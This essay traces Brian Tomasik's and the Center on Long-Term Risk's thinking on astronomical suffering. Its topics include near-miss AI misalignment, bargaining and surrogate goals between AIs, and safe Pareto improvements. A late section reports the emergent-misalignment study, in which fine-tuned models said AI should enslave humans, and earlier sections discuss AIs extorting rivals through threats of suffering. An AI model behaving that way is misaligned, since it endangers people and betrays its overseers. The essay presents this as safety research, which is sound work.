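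Aliens might colonize the same region if humans don't, and they might be crueler. Suppose colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by aliens 1 unit. Judged by suffering alone, human colonization would then be better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 percent. But colonization started by humans might not stay guided by human values. If the chance of that is 50 percent, and the result would be as bad as alien colonization, the expected suffering from human colonization is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units, so the chance of aliens has to exceed 75 percent.

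Aliens could also lose control of their AIs. When Tomasik allows for this, the threshold is 50 percent if an uncontrolled AI causes no suffering and 87.5 percent if it causes three units. He found it hard to believe that aliens were so likely to arrive, and in the *Summary* he gives a 67 percent probability to the view that planets like Earth are rare. Still, he names this comparison as a main reason for his uncertainty about colonization.

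Tomasik nonetheless advises people who want to reduce suffering not to fight space colonization. He expects somebody to develop the technology whatever they do, and the developers to eventually hold most of the power, so he thinks outright opposition has only a tiny chance of success. If opponents of suffering accept colonization in return for precautions, such as not spreading wildlife or running painful simulations, they are more likely to get part of what they want. They also gain if colonization turns out to reduce suffering, which he thinks is about 30 percent likely. He also fears that a hostile campaign would make people hate "suffering reducers", although almost everyone already wants to prevent suffering. Carl Shulman had urged this cooperative approach on Tomasik, who resisted it before accepting it.

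### Would an uncontrolled AI be worse?

An AI that escaped human control might kill every person and animal on Earth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014, Tomasik considers whether this would at least leave less suffering in the long run. His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

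Such an AI would need robot workers, virtual scientists and experiments. Once its factories were running, though, most of the work might be mechanical, and a finished paperclip needs no further computation. People want a great variety of experiences, which only minds can have. They would probably be more compassionate than a typical AI, but they are also more interested in creating minds like their own, and some are sadists. Tomasik gave each consideration a made-up score, negative for suffering caused and positive for suffering prevented.

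| Consideration | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behavior, such as obsessive research | −10 | no score |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | no score | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | no score | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no score | −100 |
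| Sadists with computing power | no score | −15 |
| Expanding the universe or multiverse, if physics allows it | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no score | +50 |

The scores add up to −210 for the uncontrolled AI and about −228 for the human-inspired one. This gap means little, because Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars" and changing one assumption can shift a total by more than the gap. For example, an AI whose goal was to minimize something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe instead of expanding it. Tomasik would then replace −100 with perhaps +50, raising the uncontrolled AI's total to −60. In the *Summary*, he leans very slightly the other way, giving a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would bring less suffering.

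One of his practical suggestions, which does not depend on the totals, is that people who worry about suffering could promote AI designs that do less harm if they fail. For example, if designers lose control of an AI, he would much rather it were a minimizer than a maximizer.

### The near miss

In the 2014 essay, Tomasik also suggests that the danger of accidentally creating suffering humans may be greatest when an AI's makers almost succeed in giving it human values but humans can no longer correct it. A paperclip maximizer has little reason to fill the universe with people, whereas an AI that aims to create happy people might create suffering ones by mistake.

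He develops the argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* on his website, Reducing Suffering, where he also points to David Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses. An AI might have a perfect description of what humans value, and its makers might tell it to maximize that value, but a cosmic ray or a programming mistake could turn a plus sign into a minus. The AI would then create the worst future it could by human standards and fill galaxies with torment.

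Suppose an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the most suffering that the reachable universe could hold. An AI that cares about suffering could then prevent at most that millionth. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a flipped sign makes the AI maximize suffering instead, the expected harm is ten millionths of the maximum, or ten times the greatest possible benefit. On these numbers, people who hate suffering should not try to put that concern into the AI.

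Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. It assumes that a sign error cannot make an AI without any concern for suffering produce it. This is true of an AI that cares only about paperclips, but hardly of one that has learned ordinary human values, since ordinary people hate suffering too. Engineers can also guard against sign errors with error-correcting memory and independent checks. In the essay's second, somewhat more realistic example, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but gets their brains slightly wrong, and they live with severe mental illness. Suffering would be much less concentrated in this future, because the AI is not aiming at it.

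If these cases are representative, research on aligning AI with human values could at first make near misses more likely. The risk would be almost zero with no such research, rise to a peak as research progressed, and return to zero with perfect research. Whether more research reduces this risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on, which Tomasik does not claim to know. He is also unsure whether near misses are the worst outcomes overall. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid the most extreme suffering, which a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid if a simulation required it.

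As an example of a near miss among humans, Tomasik describes an animal advocate who persuades a woman to care about animals. The advocate is horrified when she concludes that wilderness is full of misery and campaigns to reduce the amount of wilderness. Her reasoning is essentially Tomasik's own case for habitat loss.

### A changing verdict on MIRI

Doubts like these led to Tomasik's changes of mind about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Essays on Reducing Suffering, he earmarked his 2009 donation for a topic more closely related to suffering than MIRI's usual work. He then went back to supporting Vegan Outreach because MIRI sought to reduce the risk of human extinction and he was not sure a friendly AI would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer.

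By 2014 Tomasik rated MIRI's effect as "very positive with high variance", although he still had no answer to the question about paperclips. His new reason was that AI safety seemed the best area for compromise between people who want less suffering and people who want more happiness. He also saw some promise in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to have AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. But in the *Summary* he gives a 0.5 percent chance that humanity's AI will follow a design very close to CEV.

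The 2014 AI essay has a more specific argument for MIRI. Killer drones or engineered germs might cause havoc on Earth, but the fully general AI that MIRI studies would colonize space, where Tomasik expects most future suffering to occur. Even so, he gives MIRI only a 53 percent chance of reducing suffering in the far future, and gives FRI, his own institute, 58 percent. Estimates this close to 50 percent fit his view that research should come before campaigning, but they also show that he had little confidence that FRI would reduce suffering rather than increase it.

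The Effective Altruism Foundation was less hesitant about MIRI. Its *Donation Recommendations 2018* calls MIRI's work particularly valuable because MIRI's theoretical research seemed the approach to AI alignment most likely to produce safeguards against the worst outcomes.

### FRI's researchers define s-risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object that this definition puts extinction in the same category as a future full of torment. They therefore define suffering risks, or s-risks, separately as risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". For example, a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy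 ones would be an s-risk but not necessarily an existential risk.

A footnote says that Tomasik "essentially coined the term", and the article directs readers to his space essay for ways such suffering could arise. The Effective Altruism Foundation's projects page credits CLR with developing the concept. Both can be right, since Tomasik supplied the term and many of the scenarios, and Althaus and Gloor made them a category to consider alongside existential risk.

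Althaus and Gloor also changed the argument. Tomasik's case rests on his estimate that colonization would increase suffering. They do not repeat that estimate, and they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering when the two are weighted equally. Their argument depends on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 100 to 1, someone who requires 1,000 to 1 will think it bad on balance to make such a future more likely. Some prominent effective altruists expected a ratio of a million to one, according to Althaus and Gloor, who consider that far too optimistic.

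Althaus and Gloor also point out that the chance of at least one disaster can be high even if each scenario is unlikely. Ten independent scenarios with a 5 percent chance each give about a 40 percent chance that at least one happens. They acknowledge that the same reasoning applies to accidental happiness. It therefore mainly supports prioritizing s-risks for people who already give suffering extra weight. They suggest "worst-case AI safety", which would focus on preventing the worst failures, much as Tomasik had proposed designs that fail less badly. They add the danger that an AI might threaten to cause suffering to extort something from a compassionate rival. They keep Tomasik's advice to cooperate with those who want humanity to spread through space.

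Sotala and Gloor (2017) discussed the idea in an academic journal, *Informatica*, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They define an s-risk as one that would bring severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Althaus and Gloor instead compare the suffering with the amount expected in the future. The two standards can conflict. If the future will probably contain a trillion times Earth's past suffering anyway, an event that adds a thousand times Earth's past suffering meets the *Informatica* definition but is insignificant by Althaus and Gloor's.

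Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that if some fates are worse than death for a person, some may be worse than extinction for a civilization. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients said being incontinent, bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube would be worse than death. These patients were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced, so Sotala and Gloor also point to people who choose euthanasia. Neither kind of evidence shows how to add up lives across a civilization, and moral theories disagree about how to do that.

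They deal with this by sorting outcomes into three levels of severity. In the mildest, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In the second, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In the worst, they outnumber them among all the people who will ever live. A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two in exchange for a larger number of happy lives, but never the third. The scheme is crude because it counts lives without measuring how good or bad they are, so a future in which 49 percent of people are tortured and 51 percent are mildly content would not fall into either of the two worse categories.

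Sotala and Gloor credit Tomasik with the idea of suffering subroutines, one of their three ways that a superintelligence could cause s-risks. They take the other two from Bostrom: "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats conscious beings that it simulates, and "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but its future goes irreparably wrong. They add that a superintelligence could also prevent suffering, and that some ordinary AI safety work would help. They drop the choice between a controlled and an uncontrolled AI as the central question, and recommend work that reduces the risk of either extinction or suffering without increasing the other, which people with very different values could support.

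Max Daniel presented the idea of s-risks to newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston. In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) said that reducing these risks was FRI's main focus and referred listeners to Althaus and Gloor's article for more detail. The talk's full title calls s-risks "the worst existential risks", which is simpler for beginners but drops the distinction Althaus and Gloor had made.

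### Tranquilism

Gloor also offered a different reason to give suffering priority. *Tranquilism* (2017), which Sotala and Gloor quote at length, argues that happiness is the absence of suffering. When people are not enjoying themselves, they start to crave pleasure, and this craving is a kind of suffering. On this view, pleasure is valuable because it drives out cravings and other discomforts, such as thirst, boredom, worry or a tight shoe. A person deep in meditation or absorbed in a game may feel no intense pleasure and still lack nothing.

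In the *Summary*, Tomasik divides the altruistic part of his values into 90 percent negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering and 10 percent concern for other things, including happiness, love and knowledge. He leans toward the view that small, everyday pains "don't really matter". For a tranquilist, by contrast, even the discomfort of a tight shoe matters a little, and no amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for it.

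This makes tranquilism less vulnerable to the sequence argument against threshold views. Tranquilists reject its last step because they don't think happiness outweighs even mild pain. But tranquilism implies that the discomfort of an enormous number of tight shoes might be worse than one person's torture, and that a universe full of bliss is no better than an empty one. It also depends on a disputed claim about psychology. Many people would say that they can be perfectly content, with no craving, and still benefit from hearing a wonderful piece of music.

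### Wild animals and EAF's turn to AI

This research had become important to EAF, which reports that it allocated half of its unrestricted donations from 2016 to FRI (CHF 438,622 of CHF 877,918). Sentience Politics, EAF's political project for animals, got CHF 90,630. Donors who earmarked their gifts favored Sentience Politics, giving it CHF 134,687 and FRI only CHF 52,394. EAF considered donors' wishes when it divided the unrestricted money, but it also relied on its board's judgment of which projects were most effective.

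EAF was still working on wild animals in 2017, when Persis Eskander founded Wild-Animal Suffering Research, a largely independent EAF project that looked for ways to reduce suffering in natural ecosystems. EAF says the project was inspired by the staggering number of wild animals and the principle that an animal's species should not determine whether its suffering counts. It does not mention Tomasik there, although his 2009 essay had made much the same case.

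In 2019 the project merged with Utility Farm, an American group, to form Wild Animal Initiative. The new organization focused on the research that Tomasik had wanted to come first and set habitat clearance aside. It pays scientists to study the welfare of wild animals and how to measure it. Its grants in June 2026 included work on frogs.

By the time of the merger, the Effective Altruism Foundation had explained in its 2018 recommendations why it put AI first. It wrote that wild animals were very plausibly the largest source of suffering at present, but that some s-risks were larger still and people had a significant chance of affecting them. It thought very bad futures were about 100 times less likely than very good ones, but that the risk was still too large to ignore. It thought the best argument for funding wild-animal work was that attempts to influence the distant future might be bound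 to fail, because nobody can foresee their effects.

That doubt influences Tomasik's own giving. In a June 2022 note at the top of his charity recommendations, Tomasik (2014) ranks the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate research group that he advises, first for the long-run future, with CLR close behind. But he plans to donate his own wealth over time to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare, and his favorite is the Humane Slaughter Association. He explains that he wants to reduce some suffering in the near term to avoid feeling that he is "possibly wasting my life on excessive speculation".

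## From compromise between value systems to conflict between AIs, 2013 to 2026

Tomasik's advice to accept space colonization in return for precautions applies a more general argument about bargaining. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI so capable that the winner could impose its values on everything within reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including all the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wildlife habitat disappears.

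### Why sharing control can beat fighting for it

Each side rates total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning, each can expect 50 from a fight. But the ecologists may care more about variety and large animals than about vast numbers of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove only 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of each kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory, in which case both sides would get 60 for certain.

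The gain comes from diminishing returns, because a side with partial control can satisfy its most important wishes first. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − A²/100 when the welfarists get A. The ecologists lose only one point when the welfarists gain their first 10.

If the sides are unequal, they still have to choose a point on the curve. Tomasik uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the two sides' gains over what they could expect from fighting and picks the division with the largest product. Here the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning:

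| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 95.16 | 2 | 15.16 | 30.32 |
| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.72 | 80 | 24.72 | 0 | 0 |

The best bargain gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Very small movements gain even more in proportion. On the same curve, Nash's rule would raise a movement with a 1 percent chance of winning from 1 to about 6, and its rival from 99 to 99.6. This result is attractive to people with rare values like Tomasik's, but it depends entirely on the majority losing little from its first concessions.

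Tomasik admits that such bargains favor the powerful and sees no way to avoid this. He also warns against settling too early, because he expected concern for wild animals to grow. Some agents would not bargain at all. An agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size would prefer a 50 percent chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, because the gamble has twice the expected value. People with sacred values often become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money. Some deep ecologists may be like this, and Tomasik notes that robot animals would not satisfy everyone who values real predators.

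Enforcement is a harder problem. Courts and contracts hold people to their bargains on Earth, but a faction that controlled the first AGI would have no opponent left to make it keep its promises. Distance makes enforcement harder still, because Tomasik calculates that each round of talks in a congress for our supercluster of galaxies would take 110 million years. Its members might never be able to check whether distant regions had kept their word. He thinks factions should divide the future before anyone sends out the first probes, and he calls for research on how to make compromise work in such conditions. He credits much of the essay's thinking to Carl Shulman.

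### Being nice to rivals

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), which Tomasik wrote except for one section, applies the idea to everyday dealings between groups. Its example is a fair where two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 signups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings 15 to that club alone. Each club thinks the other does harm, so it subtracts half a point for every signup the other gets.

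If both clubs help with the organizing, each scores 10. If both work only on their booths, each scores 7.5. If just one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a club gains 10 points by working on its own booth whatever its rival does, yet both clubs score less if they both do this than if they both help.

Tomasik answers that the fair will probably happen again next year. People remember who helped them, reputations spread, and each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that protects everyone. He therefore recommends giving people with other values significant help when it requires little sacrifice, and stopping if they prove uncooperative. He asks people not to cheat even in secret, since one slip could ruin their reputation. He wants supporters of space colonization to make a concession too, by working to make it more humane instead of more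 likely.

Tomasik calls his reasons for cooperating "weak arguments", and most of them apply only when others can see what someone does and respond. In the 2013 essay he describes the race to control AGI as a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once. His best reasons are therefore weakest in that race, which also has the highest stakes.

### Cooperation with distant agents

Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at FRI, wrote the remaining section of the 2014 essay, and his argument applies even when the game is played only once. It uses an idea that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two players reason in the same way, they will probably make the same choice, so a player who cooperates has reason to expect the other to cooperate. With the scores from the fair, cooperating has the higher expected score if the chance of matching choices is above 90 percent, and at exactly 90 percent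 both options have an expected score of 8.75. The argument treats a choice as evidence about what the other player will do, so decision theorists who consider only the effects of a choice reject it.

Oesterheld doubts that most people are similar enough for this to matter between humans. But the universe, or a multiverse, may be large enough to contain many agents who think about decisions exactly as he does but have different values. Some of them may care about what happens on Earth. If he promotes their values here, they are more likely to promote his where they live. He developed this idea in a 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation, and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

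The institute's later work was more skeptical. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2024 post arguing that the idea probably offers little practical guidance to humans and early AIs, because agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values. If the agents who reason like Oesterheld mostly want what he wants, he has little to gain from trading with them.

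His section appears in Tomasik's essay and supports the same advice, but its reasoning comes from Hofstadter and other decision theorists.

### Threats and wars between AIs

Althaus and Gloor had warned that an AI might extort a compassionate rival by threatening to cause suffering. Oesterheld proposed a defense in unpublished work in 2016. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann then published the first blog post on it and coined the term "surrogate goals". That page dates the post to 2017, but the institute's list of outputs dates it to 2018.

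Suppose an AI would hand over resources to stop a rival from torturing simulated people. Before anyone threatens it, its designers also make it hate something harmless, such as a certain pattern of lights, slightly more than it hates the torture. A rival would then do better to threaten it with the lights. If the AI still gives in just as often as before, the rival loses nothing, and if bargaining fails, nobody gets hurt. But the rival has to believe that the AI hates the lights, or it will threaten torture instead.

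Conflict between AIs then became the institute's main subject. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation based its research on *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda by Jesse Clifton. The agenda combines game theory, machine learning and international relations to look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from fighting each other. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement would usually have been better for both. Tomasik had made the same point in 2013, citing the political scientist James Fearon.

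Clifton's group also built and tested cooperative programs. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Maxime Riché trained programs with a method called learning tit-for-tat. In two simulated dilemmas, the programs cooperated with others of their own kind and punished programs that deviated from cooperation. Tomasik had recommended similar behavior after reading about Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which simple programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Tit-for-tat was already famous, so the similarity isn't evidence that Clifton and Riché got the idea from him.

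### Safe Pareto improvements

The institute's current work on conflict is about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2021. Anthony DiGiovanni, who now leads the work, describes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If neither can check in time what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and end up at war.

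One SPI for this situation is a simulated war. The AIs make the same demands as before, but agree in advance to simulate the war and honor its result if bargaining fails. If the resource is worth 100, a real war would destroy 40, and each side has an even chance of winning everything that survives, then each side can expect 30 from the real war and 50 from the simulated one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

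Unlike Tomasik's compromise, an SPI doesn't require the parties to agree on what division would be fair. The appendix to his 2013 essay describes several rival formulas for dividing the gains without settling on one. An SPI leaves that dispute unresolved but makes a failure to agree less harmful. If it really leaves demands unchanged, neither side loses bargaining power.

The obvious objection is that making wars less destructive encourages greed. An AI that expects only a simulated war might demand 70 percent instead of 60, and its rival would then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni discusses a condition called participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to join and would do no worse than if it had given in to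 the other's demand. In the example, this guarantees each side at least 40 percent. But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances. Real AIs may not be able to do that. They might also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default. The case for working on them now is that people or early AIs could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill the humans who could have approved a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments of this kind, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. Nobody knows how likely such a mistake is, so the argument depends heavily on how bad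 a war between AIs would be.

According to CLR's overview page on surrogate goals and SPIs, Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. The page does not mention Tomasik. Both his essays and the SPI research explore ways for opponents to avoid a damaging fight, but there is no documented influence of the essays on the research.

### The dispute over stating pessimistic views

In 2019 EAF tried to practice compromise within effective altruism. In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) advised people who write about reducing suffering in the long-term future and recommended both of Tomasik's compromise essays. They worried that a reader who thinks the future will contain more bad than good might take that idea literally, act on their own calculations against almost everyone else's views, and try to cause human extinction.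 They thought an attempt would probably fail or backfire, could increase suffering, and would turn people against everyone working to reduce s-risks.

They therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They asked people who discussed the deeper questions anyway to include some of the best opposing arguments and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They did not ask anyone to lie, and they wanted writers to choose honesty over cooperation if they could not reconcile the two. In the companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), Nick Beckstead asked other effective altruists to pay more attention to the concerns of suffering-focused people. Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had also employed Muehlhauser.

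Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who had become a doctoral student in philosophy, criticized the arrangement in an essay that October, objecting that EAF was privately encouraging scholars to keep quiet about a philosophical position (Knutsson 2019). He wrote that EAF had essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Stefan Torges, EAF's co-director, had also asked whether he would consider changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper argues that ordinary utilitarianism can also require killing everyone, if happier beings would take their place.

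Knutsson saw the guidelines in July 2019, the month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million. Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, but he had no proof that the grant depended on them and did not accuse EAF's staff of malice. Open Philanthropy told him it had nothing to add to its public description of the grant. In a separate account of his messages to Torges, Knutsson reports that Torges said he could share nothing further, and later that EAF did not want to engage with him on the issue. EAF defended the guidelines in public discussion elsewhere, arguing that they let people state their views honestly and that balanced writing would win over more effective altruists.

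The timing of the grant does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for silence. Knutsson's complaint about secrecy is better supported, because readers could not know that a writer was following private advice about which conclusions to leave out. EAF had good reason to worry about violence, but writers can oppose violence and still argue that the future looks bad. Tomasik did something similar when he estimated that colonization would increase suffering but told readers not to fight it, and Vollmer and colleagues link to the passage where he explains why.

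The bargain was also uneven. Suffering-focused writers were asked to hold back one of their central claims, while the other side mostly had to mention dangers it already considered bad. Tomasik's theory predicts this, since compromises reflect the parties' relative power. EAF was the weaker party, and its guidelines list better access to large donors among the expected benefits.

### The institute since 2021

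The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became independent of EAF in late 2021, and EAF went into liquidation on 16 December 2024. CLR is now a British charity with two main research agendas, one on SPIs and the other on "model personas", which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's behavior. CLR's researchers used to concentrate on measuring traits that might lead an AI to cause suffering during a conflict. Niels Warncke explains in CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* that they now want to understand how such traits emerge and how to steer them. They also study motives for cruelty outside conflict, such as sadism.

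Warncke worked with Jan Betley and others on the best-known experiment in this line, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They further trained existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked the models about subjects unrelated to coding. The models gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, in as many as 50 percent of cases. The broader misbehavior did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models were learning something about the apparent intention behind the code, not just how to write insecure code.

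Harmless training data can have a similar effect. In another study that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists, an average of 15.9 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the same kind of test were misaligned after it learned to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

Daniel Tan, Warncke and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training has less reason to change the model's general habits. CLR's researchers later found that similar prompts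 could still bring the unwanted trait back.

These experiments show that training can unintentionally produce malice, which is one way an AI might come to cause suffering deliberately. They do not show that a powerful AI would have such motives or act on them. As in Tomasik's near misses, a small error spoils a mostly well-behaved system, but he was thinking of mistakes in an AI's goals, whereas here a model generalizes too far from a few examples.

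Neither of CLR's main agendas is about wild animals or digital sentience, and it appears to have published nothing specifically on either since 2017, though it still hosts Tomasik's essays on both. Digital sentience still matters to CLR's mission because suffering on an astronomical scale would probably have to occur mostly in digital minds. If software can't suffer, a war between AIs could still be catastrophic for people and animals, but it would be much less likely to cause suffering on that scale.

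Some CLR researchers have also offered an argument for giving priority to the near term, as Tomasik does with his own money. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé start from how hard it is to predict an action's effects on the far future. They propose setting aside the effects for which a person has no idea which action is best, and deciding based on the rest. Their method can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though they argue that a natural extension prevents anyone from exploiting this. They conclude that the method favors helping in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. By that standard, a donation to make slaughter less painful may be easier to justify than one to CLR.
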